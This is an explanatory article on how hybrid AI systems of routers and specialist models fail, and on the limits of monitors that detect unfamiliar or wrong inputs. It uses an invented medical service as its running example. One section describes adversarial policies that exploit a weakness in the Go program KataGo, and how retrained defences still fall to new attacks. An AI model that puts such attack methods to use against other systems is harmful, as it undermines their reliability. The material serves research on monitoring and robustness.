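# Detecting failure in hybrid AI systems built from specialists

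## Hybrid AI systems and the ways they fail

A hybrid AI system combines different kinds of components, including specialists, to handle a request. A specialist is a component for one narrow kind of task, such as a trained model that classifies photographs or a rule-based program that looks up drug doses. A router decides which specialist, if any, receives a request. Many hybrid systems also contain a general model, which is a broad language model that plans the work, calls specialists or writes the final answer.

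Researchers more often use the term "compound AI system," which *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces to a blog post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. That survey reserves the term for systems built around a large language model, while *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) applies it to any system that uses several interacting components for AI tasks. A hybrid system must contain specialists but does not need a language model.

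### An invented medical service

A hypothetical medical service answers 10,000 requests a day using three specialists. One trained model classifies photographs of skin, and another examines eye scans (photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye) for damage from diabetes. The third is a rule-based program that looks up pairs of drugs in a table of known interactions. A router assigns each request, and a general model writes the reply. Nurses are the fallback and handle requests when no specialist is suitable.

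Researchers have built systems much like this one. In *SOLVE-Med* (2025), a router sends medical questions to one or more of ten small language models, each trained further on one specialty, and an orchestrator merges their answers. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), a classifier identifies what the user wants, and a fixed mapping then selects the components that respond.

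Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes sends the invented service a retinal photograph from her optician and asks whether the disease has affected her eyes. Her request passes through five steps:

1. An intake program separates the picture from the text and records her age, her diagnosis and the camera model.
2. The router computes a score for each specialist, say 0.95 for eye scans, 0.03 for skin and 0.02 for drug interactions, and passes the picture to the eye specialist.
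3. The eye specialist returns a short record: no diabetic damage beyond the mild stage.
4. The general model combines that record with her medical history and arrives at a recommendation, another scan in a year.
5. The general model writes the reply in plain language.

She receives two friendly paragraphs. Had one of the five steps gone wrong, they would probably have looked much the same.

The router chooses a specialist before any of them has processed the picture. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this design with a cascade, in which a model that needs little compute always runs first and the system calls other models only when necessary. A router avoids those extra calls as long as its estimate is right, but it risks sending a request to the wrong specialist.

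### Five kinds of failure

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish faults, errors and failures, which people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the service does not deliver what it should. In the invented service, a mislabelled training picture would be a fault, a wrong entry in the eye specialist's record would be an error, and false reassurance for the patient would be a failure. The distinction is useful because a system can still correct an error before it reaches anyone.

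The router may choose the wrong specialist. For example, a man photographs a rash on his eyelid and writes that his eye itches. The word "eye" raises the score of the eye specialist, so the router chooses it, even though it was trained only on images of retinas and the skin specialist could have handled the picture.

Sometimes no suitable specialist exists. Suppose a parent sends a photograph of a child's sore throat, which none of the three specialists covers. The router's scores still add up to one, so one specialist must score highest. Without a rule for declining, the router sends the photograph to the skin specialist, which returns the name of a skin condition. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026), a theoretical paper that starts from the errors of human experts, calls cases like the eyelid routing-induced and cases like the throat coverage-induced.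 A better router would have helped the man with the rash, but no choice among the three specialists would help the child. The system has to abstain in such cases, either by declining to answer or by passing the request to the fallback.

Even when a request reaches the right specialist, the specialist can get the answer wrong. The eye specialist may receive a sharp retinal photograph of the kind it was built to read and still miss a few tiny bleeds. Rerouting the photograph would not help, because the service has no better specialist for it.

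A different kind of failure occurs when later components accept a wrong result. Suppose the skin specialist labels a melanoma as a harmless mole, while the patient writes that the mole has doubled in size and bleeds. The general model receives both the label and the patient's message but still writes a reassuring reply. The skin specialist made the first mistake, but the service had evidence against the label and didn't act on it. The label was also a silent failure, meaning a wrong result that arrives in the expected format with no error message, whereas a crash would have stopped the request. Silent failures are common in practice. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) found that about half of 150 production incidents involved wrong output that passed every health check.

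Finally, performance can decline over time even when nobody changes the code. For example, clinics replace their cameras, and the new pictures have slightly different colours. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a component receives in use differs from its training data. The drug program has no training data, but its performance also declines as new medicines reach the market, because its table has no entry for them. Each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so the decline is visible only in the rate of mistakes over weeks or months.

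One bad reply can involve several of these failures. If the eye specialist returns "no damage" for the eyelid rash and the general model passes that on as good news, the router chose badly and the general model accepted a meaningless result. A check at either point could have prevented the reply.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose each of the five steps in the invented service succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is

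0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or 90.4%. Of 10,000 requests a day, about 961 contain at least one error, even though no single step goes wrong more than one time in fifty.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then all *t* steps succeed with probability *pᵗ*, and overall success falls to a level *s* after roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Overall success drops below one half at 35 steps if each step succeeds 98% of the time, and at 69 steps if each succeeds 99% of the time. That one-point improvement roughly doubles the chain length at which this happens, and in the medical service it would cut the requests with an error from 961 a day to about 490.

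The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that accuracy stays constant along the chain and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and real systems violate all of them. If all five steps failed on the same requests, such as the blurred photographs, 98% of requests would still go through without error, compared with 90% if the steps always failed on different requests. The result for independent failures is therefore near the bottom of the possible range, at least when errors are this rare.

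Self-correction probably matters more, especially in long chains. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. They chose these rates for illustration rather than measuring them, but the model shows how much can depend on recovery. A system has little chance of recovering from an error that none of its components has detected.

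### Three boundaries of competence

An obvious way to detect trouble is to check whether a request is within a specialist's competence. "Competence" can refer to three different boundaries, which engineers and researchers have often treated separately.

A component's operational design domain is the written set of conditions under which its developers intend it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists conditions such as restrictions on geography, environment and time of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the operating domain of a whole system from the more detailed design domain of one AI component inside it. For example, the invented service as a whole might accept any adult patient, while its eye specialist accepts only adults with diabetes.

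Real medical products state such conditions in writing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared EyeArt, a program that looks for diabetic eye damage, for use in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with such damage. The clearance names three camera models, and the program's specification requires pictures of at least 1.69 megapixels with a 45-degree field of view. EyeArt can also abstain by returning "ungradable" instead of a positive or negative result. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a similar record for every medical AI component, listing its patient population, inputs, exclusions and fallback.

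A second boundary separates in-distribution inputs, which resemble the data in a component's training set, from out-of-distribution inputs, which do not. There is no agreed standard for how much resemblance is enough. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows photographs brightened enough to lower a classifier's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, and points out that nobody can say for certain whether they still count as in-distribution.

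Guérin and colleagues prefer a boundary that depends on the model's answers. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is in fact correct:

*D_f* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

Here *x* is an input, *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the true answer. Two models with the same training data will usually have different scopes. (Usage of the term varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of scope when the model's internal representation lacks the features its prediction relies on.) Model scope is the boundary that matters to a patient, but nobody can determine it in advance, since that would require the true answer for every possible input.

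The table gives four inputs to the invented eye specialist, whose design domain lists three cameras.

| Input | Operational design domain | Training distribution | Model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture from a listed camera; specialist finds the damage | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Similar picture from a listed camera; specialist misses tiny bleeds | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Listed camera, but a rare eye condition absent from the training data; specialist still answers correctly | Inside | Outside | Inside |
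| Unlisted camera that also supplied training pictures; specialist answers correctly | Outside | Inside | Inside |

The picture with the missed bleeds is the dangerous one because it meets every written condition and looks like the training data, so a check on either boundary would let it through. Ordinary training can produce gaps like this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model whose settings produced the best overall score but left it unable to recognise one particular traffic sign. With the unlisted camera, a check on the written conditions would make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. Such mismatches between written conditions and data do occur. When Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared a set of aircraft-landing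 images with the design domain they had specified, only about 64% of the training images fell inside it.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

A monitor checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs and raises an alarm when it detects signs of failure. Most monitors produce a score, where a higher score means stronger signs of failure, and raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled cases that do. Dario and colleagues make a similar comparison in safety engineering terms, weighing the hazards a monitor removes and the hazards it leaves against the safe cases it wrongly rejects.

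Of eight requests to the invented service, three fail, and the monitor gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five succeed, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches two of the three failures, a detection rate of 67%, and raises one false alarm among the five successes, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all three failures but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%.

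Each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, so researchers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. The eight requests form 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure at 0.9 outscores all five successes, the failure at 0.6 outscores four, and the failure at 0.3 outscores three. The failure therefore scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A monitor that scored at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

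A monitor with a good AUROC can still send nurses mostly false alarms to check, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. On a day with 961 failures among 10,000 requests, it raises about 769 correct alarms and 904 false ones, so a little under half of the alarms are real. If the service improves until only 100 of the 10,000 requests fail, the same monitor raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real.

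## Why a specialist does not know where its competence ends

Training a classifier means adjusting it until it can tell a fixed set of classes apart. This does not require it to recognise an input that belongs to none of them. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs, and the only labels it can give an aeroplane are "cat" and "dog". It can be as confident about the aeroplane's label as about a real cat's.

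### How an aeroplane gets a confident label

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes and logits *z*, the formula is

*p*(cat) = e^*z*(cat) / (e^*z*(cat) + e^*z*(dog))

Suppose a clear photograph of a cat gets a logit of 7 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". Then

*p*(cat) = e⁷ / (e⁷ + e³) = 1,096.6 / (1,096.6 + 20.1) ≈ 0.982

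An aeroplane offers less evidence for either class, so suppose its logits are 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". Then

*p*(cat) = e² / (e² + e⁻²) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.14) ≈ 0.982

The model's confidence is 98% both times. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 in each case, so the probabilities do not show that both of the aeroplane's logits were low. The model would output 50% only if the two logits were equal, and training on cats and dogs does not teach it to produce equal logits for aeroplanes.

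The aeroplane's logits can differ because a classifier relies on features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from a picture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an aeroplane may happen to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. If pointed shapes count towards "cat", for instance, a tail fin might be enough. In the invented medical service, the eye specialist can make the same kind of mistake with the photograph of the itchy eyelid. The photograph shows none of the marks that diabetes leaves on a retina, so the specialist confidently returns "no damage".

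### What uncertainty and distance measure

Many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs reuse a trained classifier. Some flag an input when the classifier is uncertain about its label, and others when the input's features lie far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that neither approach measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A model's uncertainty shows how hard it is to choose among its labels, and that choice can be hard even for familiar inputs. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contain several objects and so have more than one right label. Models trained on ImageNet are unusually uncertain about these pictures. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate them from pictures of classes outside the training set, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

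The reverse error, accepting unfamiliar inputs, is also common. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, uncertainty-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Using the distance between features to detect unfamiliar inputs fails for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Since its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. A standard distance score separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

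A better distance formula can only help so much. To find out how much, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign pictures, an advantage that a real monitor wouldn't have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They also found that most features are irrelevant to the task and obscure the few that help. Keeping only the most useful ones raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that best revealed one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, and engineers seldom know in advance which foreign inputs will arrive.

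### Larger models and training on outliers

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally improves detection. The improvement is slow when foreign pictures resemble familiar ones. Even with features from the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the simple classifier trained on both kinds of picture stayed below an AUROC of 0.95. They treat that shortfall as an error that no method using the same features can remove.

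Another remedy is to include foreign inputs in training. In outlier exposure, developers add foreign pictures and train the model to spread its probability evenly over its classes for each one. This improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures also fell by more than 10%, because the model had learned to assign low confidence too often.

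Developers can instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a model that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The model correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did not do so reliably for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class covers only the kinds of foreign input that developers thought to include.

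A third proposal is to estimate uncertainty about the model itself, for example by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. With little training data, many different models fit equally well, and they may disagree about an aeroplane. As familiar data accumulates, fewer models fit and the disagreement shrinks. With unlimited data it vanishes, even though aeroplanes are as unfamiliar as before.

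Anyone who uses these scores can reply that a monitor can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as long as it gives foreign inputs higher scores often enough. The figures of Li and colleagues partly support this. At a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar pictures, just over 60% of foreign ones pass, so the monitor catches just under 40% of them. Rejecting 5% of all pictures at random would catch only 5% of the foreign ones. That is a worthwhile gain for a check that takes almost no computation.

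The reply is a weaker defence of relying on such a score alone, because an average can hide a kind of input that the monitor misses almost completely. On photographs of striped textures, for example, every uncertainty method that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance. A service's operators therefore have to test a score on the foreign inputs they expect, and they learn little from those tests about inputs they don't expect.

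### What learning theory rules out

These experiments do not rule out a method that works everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues examined that possibility mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their setting, an algorithm receives only labelled examples of familiar inputs and must produce a classifier that labels familiar inputs and flags foreign ones. They call the task learnable if, for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions in a specified collection, the classifier's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows.

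For ordinary classification, the collection can include every possible distribution. Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for out-of-distribution detection. Their proof uses a condition that any learnable case must satisfy:

min *R*_α = (1 − α) · min *R*_in + α · min *R*_out

Here α is the share of the system's inputs that will be foreign, *R*_in is the error on familiar inputs, *R*_out is the error on foreign ones and *R*_α is the overall error. A single classifier has to handle both kinds of input on the left, while a separate classifier may specialise in each on the right. The condition therefore holds only if one classifier can do as well as two specialised ones.

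The condition fails when the distributions overlap. Suppose a badly blurred picture could equally well show a retina or something else. A classifier would have to accept the picture to do best on familiar inputs and reject it to do best on foreign ones, so no classifier can do best on both. It is better to accept if foreign pictures are rare and to reject if they are common, but their frequency can't be estimated from the training data, which contains none.

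Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for distributions that never overlap. It applies to models of limited flexibility when the number of possible inputs is infinite, because a finite set of training examples doesn't determine where the familiar region ends. In the invented service, the same retinal photographs are consistent with a boundary that includes images from a new clinic's camera and with one that excludes them.

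Detection is learnable in some restricted cases. With standard neural networks and no overlap between familiar and foreign inputs, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, since a fixed number of pixels allows only finitely many pictures, but that number is far too large for the result to be of much practical use. A more useful case is far out-of-distribution detection, where a minimum gap separates all foreign inputs from all familiar ones. Fang and colleagues showed that this is learnable with suitable models, and gave theoretical support for some popular softmax-based scores under particular conditions.

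They left open the harder case of foreign inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so even ranking foreign inputs above familiar ones has similar limits. Both versions conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every situation.

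In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) considered these results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relaxed the definition so that the number of examples needed can vary between distributions, with no shared upper limit. Detection then becomes learnable whenever a minimum gap exists, or without a gap if the distributions don't overlap and one of them is sufficiently smooth. They also strengthened a negative result by showing that detection can be impossible even under the relaxed definition if the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap. They suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and common benchmarks have convenient properties.

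The theory suggests that the medical service may be able to recognize a photograph of a sore throat as outside its specialist's competence, since it looks nothing like a retina, but offers no such assurance for a retinal photograph that shows a disease missing from the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would let through wrong answers to familiar ones, such as the retinal photograph with the missed bleeds. Guérin and colleagues drew this distinction, arguing that the real goal is to catch wrong answers and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for it. Earlier researchers had tested monitors on both tasks but treated them as separate problems.

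The researchers simulated a perfect detector of foreign pictures to test how well detecting them stands in for detecting a model's errors. They paired three familiar image collections with nine foreign sets each and ran two types of neural network on every pair, for 54 scenarios in total. The foreign sets contained new classes, altered pictures (such as blurred or brightened ones) or adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. Since the researchers knew where every picture came from, they could flag all the foreign pictures and none of the familiar ones. They then counted how many of the model's errors this detector caught.

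The perfect detector missed errors even on new classes, which should have been the easiest case because a model is always wrong about a class it has no label for. Its median recall (detection rate) across the 18 new-class scenarios was below 0.93, and it did worse on altered pictures and adversarial attacks.

The missed errors were mistakes on familiar inputs. Models make such mistakes even on their own training data. One network in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it was trained on. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is designed to accept these pictures.

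The opposite mismatch produces false alarms. Models often label a slightly blurred or brightened picture correctly, but a perfect detector rejects it anyway. These false alarms were common with altered pictures and never occurred with new classes.

The recall figure also depends on how many foreign inputs arrive. Suppose the eye specialist in the invented service receives 3,000 pictures a day and gives wrong answers on all 30 that are foreign. If it also misreads 3% of the other 2,970, that adds about 89 errors. A perfect detector of foreign inputs would catch 30 of the 119 errors, or about 25%. Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of foreign pictures, so such a detector can catch a far larger share of errors on a benchmark than it would in a clinic.

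The choice of test can also change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the most errors did not stand out at detecting foreign inputs. They do not recommend abandoning existing methods, because most scores invented for detecting foreign inputs can also detect errors, as long as engineers evaluate them on errors.

### Problems that resemble familiar ones

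Human specialists can misjudge their limits in a similar way. Mars uses "transitive expert error" for cases where experts apply sound methods to a problem that looks like the ones they know but has different causes. Mars distinguishes this from general overconfidence because it requires real expertise. An expert recognises a pattern and feels no doubt about a problem that a novice might find strange and approach carefully.

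Mars proposes that experts give too much weight to surface similarities, such as shared vocabulary, and that they keep the confidence and authority they earned in their own field after they have left it. Pressure to judge quickly and feedback that arrives too late to correct the expert make both problems worse. Mars extends the argument to AI systems with routers, where a specialist may return a fluent and confident answer to a question that only looks like it belongs to its field.

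A picture of this kind could easily reach the eye specialist. High blood pressure can also cause small bleeds in the retina, and a model trained only to grade diabetic damage might count them as signs of diabetes. The picture would come from a listed camera and show a real retina with real bleeds, so little about it would look unusual.

The paper is theoretical, with no new data, and it reasons about AI systems by analogy with research on people. The analogy is closest for surface similarity, since a classifier responds to shared features whatever caused them. It is weaker for authority, because a classifier has no reputation to protect. Mars predicts that experts should do worse than people with no training in either field on problems that only look familiar, and researchers could test this. The equivalent for AI would be a specialist that does worse than a general model on such inputs.

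### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is an example of a highly skilled specialist that fails without warning. It learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network during training but had to play by the normal rules.

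The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer.

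KataGo continually estimates its chance of winning. In the games it lost, that estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture, when the ring could no longer be saved. A monitor that checked for a drop in this estimate would have raised the alarm too late.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps of search.

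*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against them. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's original design. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence.

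| Program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. Training against a known attack was also effective and took little compute, but the protection did not carry over to new variants, even when a human would have found them just as easy to counter. One attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 steps per move.

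These win rates come from opponents that searched for weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of how often KataGo fails in ordinary games. They do show that a program can be highly skilled and confident in its own assessment, yet have a weakness that amateurs can learn to see. Because the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would normally create.

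## Checking conditions and inputs before the specialist runs

A monitor that examines only the input can block a request before the specialist produces a wrong answer. The simplest monitors compare the request with the specialist's operational design domain, and more complex ones compare it with the training data.

### Written rules about operating conditions

Engineers derive the rules from the system's purpose. Dario and colleagues give an example for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be in position to land on exactly one runway, the weather must be clear, and it must be daylight. They define "in position" with limits on six numbers, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and a roll of no more than 10 degrees to either side.

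Most of these rules need information that the picture doesn't contain. Satellite positioning can supply the aircraft's distance, and motion sensors can supply its tilt. Dario and colleagues' images had no record of the weather, so their monitor left out the weather rule and checked only the six numbers.

In the invented medical service, the intake program can check whether a picture meets the eye specialist's camera rule by reading data that the camera stores in the image file. A screenshot of the picture lacks those data, so engineers have to decide in advance how to handle pictures without them. Rejecting these pictures is safer, but it sends the nurses some that the specialist would have read correctly.

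Anyone can read such rules, and engineers can test values on either side of each limit. This is why such monitors can be verified and certified, as Dario and colleagues point out. The assurance covers only the conditions listed in the rules. For example, a thumbprint on the lens changes neither the patient's age nor the camera model, so the picture passes every rule unless one covers smudges.

### Ranges for simple properties

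A range check may catch a smudge because the smudge changes the image. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a statistical curve to each property's values in the training images and mark off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor raises an alarm if any of a new image's four values falls within these extremes. A thumbprint that blurs a retinal photograph would reduce its edges, perhaps by enough to trigger the alarm.

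False alarms add up as engineers add properties. If 1% of familiar pictures fall outside each range, independently of the others, the share that fails at least one check is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039

or 3.9%. If the eye specialist receives 3,000 pictures a day, that is about 118 false alarms. The number is lower if the same pictures tend to be extreme in several ways.

Range checks also miss unusual combinations. A picture can have ordinary brightness and an ordinary number of edges, but in a combination that no training picture has.

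### Distance to the training data

The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. It measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, relative to how the training data vary:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of measurements for the new input, and *μ* lists each measurement's average over the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly the measurements vary together. A deviation counts for less in directions where the training data vary a lot.

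Suppose brighter retinal photographs usually show more edges, because more blood vessels are visible. Let *b* be brightness and *e* the amount of edges, each in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes

*d* = √[(*b*² − 1.6*be* + *e*²) / 0.36]

A bright picture with many edges, at *b* = 1.5 and *e* = 1.5, has a distance of √(0.9 / 0.36) ≈ 1.6. A bright picture with few edges, at *b* = 1.5 and *e* = −1.5, has a distance of √(8.1 / 0.36) ≈ 4.7. Both pass the range checks because 1.5 standard deviations is not extreme, but the second breaks the usual pattern and may be out of focus.

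The method works poorly when the training data form separate groups. Suppose three training pictures from one camera lie at (−3, −1), (−3, 0) and (−3, 1), and three from another at (3, −1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). A new picture at (0, 0) resembles neither group, but its Mahalanobis distance is zero because it lies at the average of all six. A picture at (3, 0.5) has a distance of about 1.2, so it looks less familiar even though it lies within the second group.

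A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by ignoring the average. It is the distance to the *k*-th closest training example, *x*₍ₖ₎:

*d*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x*₍ₖ₎‖

With *k* = 2, the picture between the groups scores 3 and the picture inside the second group scores 0.5, which is the right order. Using *k* = 1 would be riskier, because a single stray training picture could make similar foreign pictures look familiar. The drawback is that the monitor has to store the training examples and search them for every request.

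Developers can also improve the Mahalanobis distance by computing a separate average for each class and using the distance to the nearest one. That works when the groups correspond to classes. In the example they correspond to cameras, so it might not help.

### Why density models can prefer foreign pictures

A density model learns a function *p*(*x*) that should be high where training data are common and low elsewhere. A system can therefore test inputs by rejecting those with low density, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this test can fail completely.

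Researchers trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. This means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture. Two other types of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help.

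Nalisnick and colleagues attribute much of the effect to variance. The house-number pictures have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest.

Even a model that describes its training data exactly can assign a higher density to foreign data. Suppose each training example consists of 100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each measurement *x* lowers the logarithm of the density by *x*²/2, so the total reduction for a typical training example is 100 × 1/2 = 50. For a typical foreign example with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the reduction is only 100 × 0.25/2 = 12.5, so its density is higher.

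In line with this explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues found that making a picture greyer raised its density, and that pictures of a single constant colour scored highest. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) connects the effect to data compression, since simple images need shorter descriptions and have correspondingly higher likelihoods.

A model trained on animals and vehicles can assign a high density to house numbers yet never generate them. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. A region with 1,000 times the density of another but a billionth of its volume holds a millionth of its probability. Simple pictures like these can vary in relatively few directions, so they may occupy a tiny volume.

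Kamkari and colleagues turned this into a test that accepts an input only if its density is high and the model also allows variation in many directions around it. The test matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same density models. Another repair, which *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes, is to reject densities that are either too high or too low:

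*S*(*x*) = |log *p*(*x*) − *H*|

where *H* is the average log density of familiar examples kept out of training. This would catch the house numbers, but not foreign pictures whose density happened to be close to the average.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar examples, and then measures its density. With this change, familiar inputs again had higher density scores than foreign ones. The method also worked when the density model received only meaningless noise instead of the picture, which suggests that much of its success comes from the comparison with the stored examples.

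### Scores that use the specialist's features

The distance examples above used brightness and edges, which a monitor can measure without running the specialist. Such simple properties reveal little about what a picture shows, so most published detectors apply the same formulas to the specialist's internal features. The score then depends on the specialist as well as the input, so, as Dario and colleagues argue, an alarm could mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the specialist has misread a familiar one. The specialist also has to at least partly process the input before the monitor can respond.

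Features also tend to leave out what the specialist's task doesn't require, as with the dogs that Li and colleagues' network could not separate from cats. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a model that identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the model's final features, barely separated smoky frames from clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. Smoke often filled only the parts of the picture that had no instruments, so the model had little need to represent it. Missing the smoke does no harm if it doesn't affect the answer, but a monitor enforcing a "no smoke" rule would need to use the picture itself.

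### Changes in appearance and changes in content

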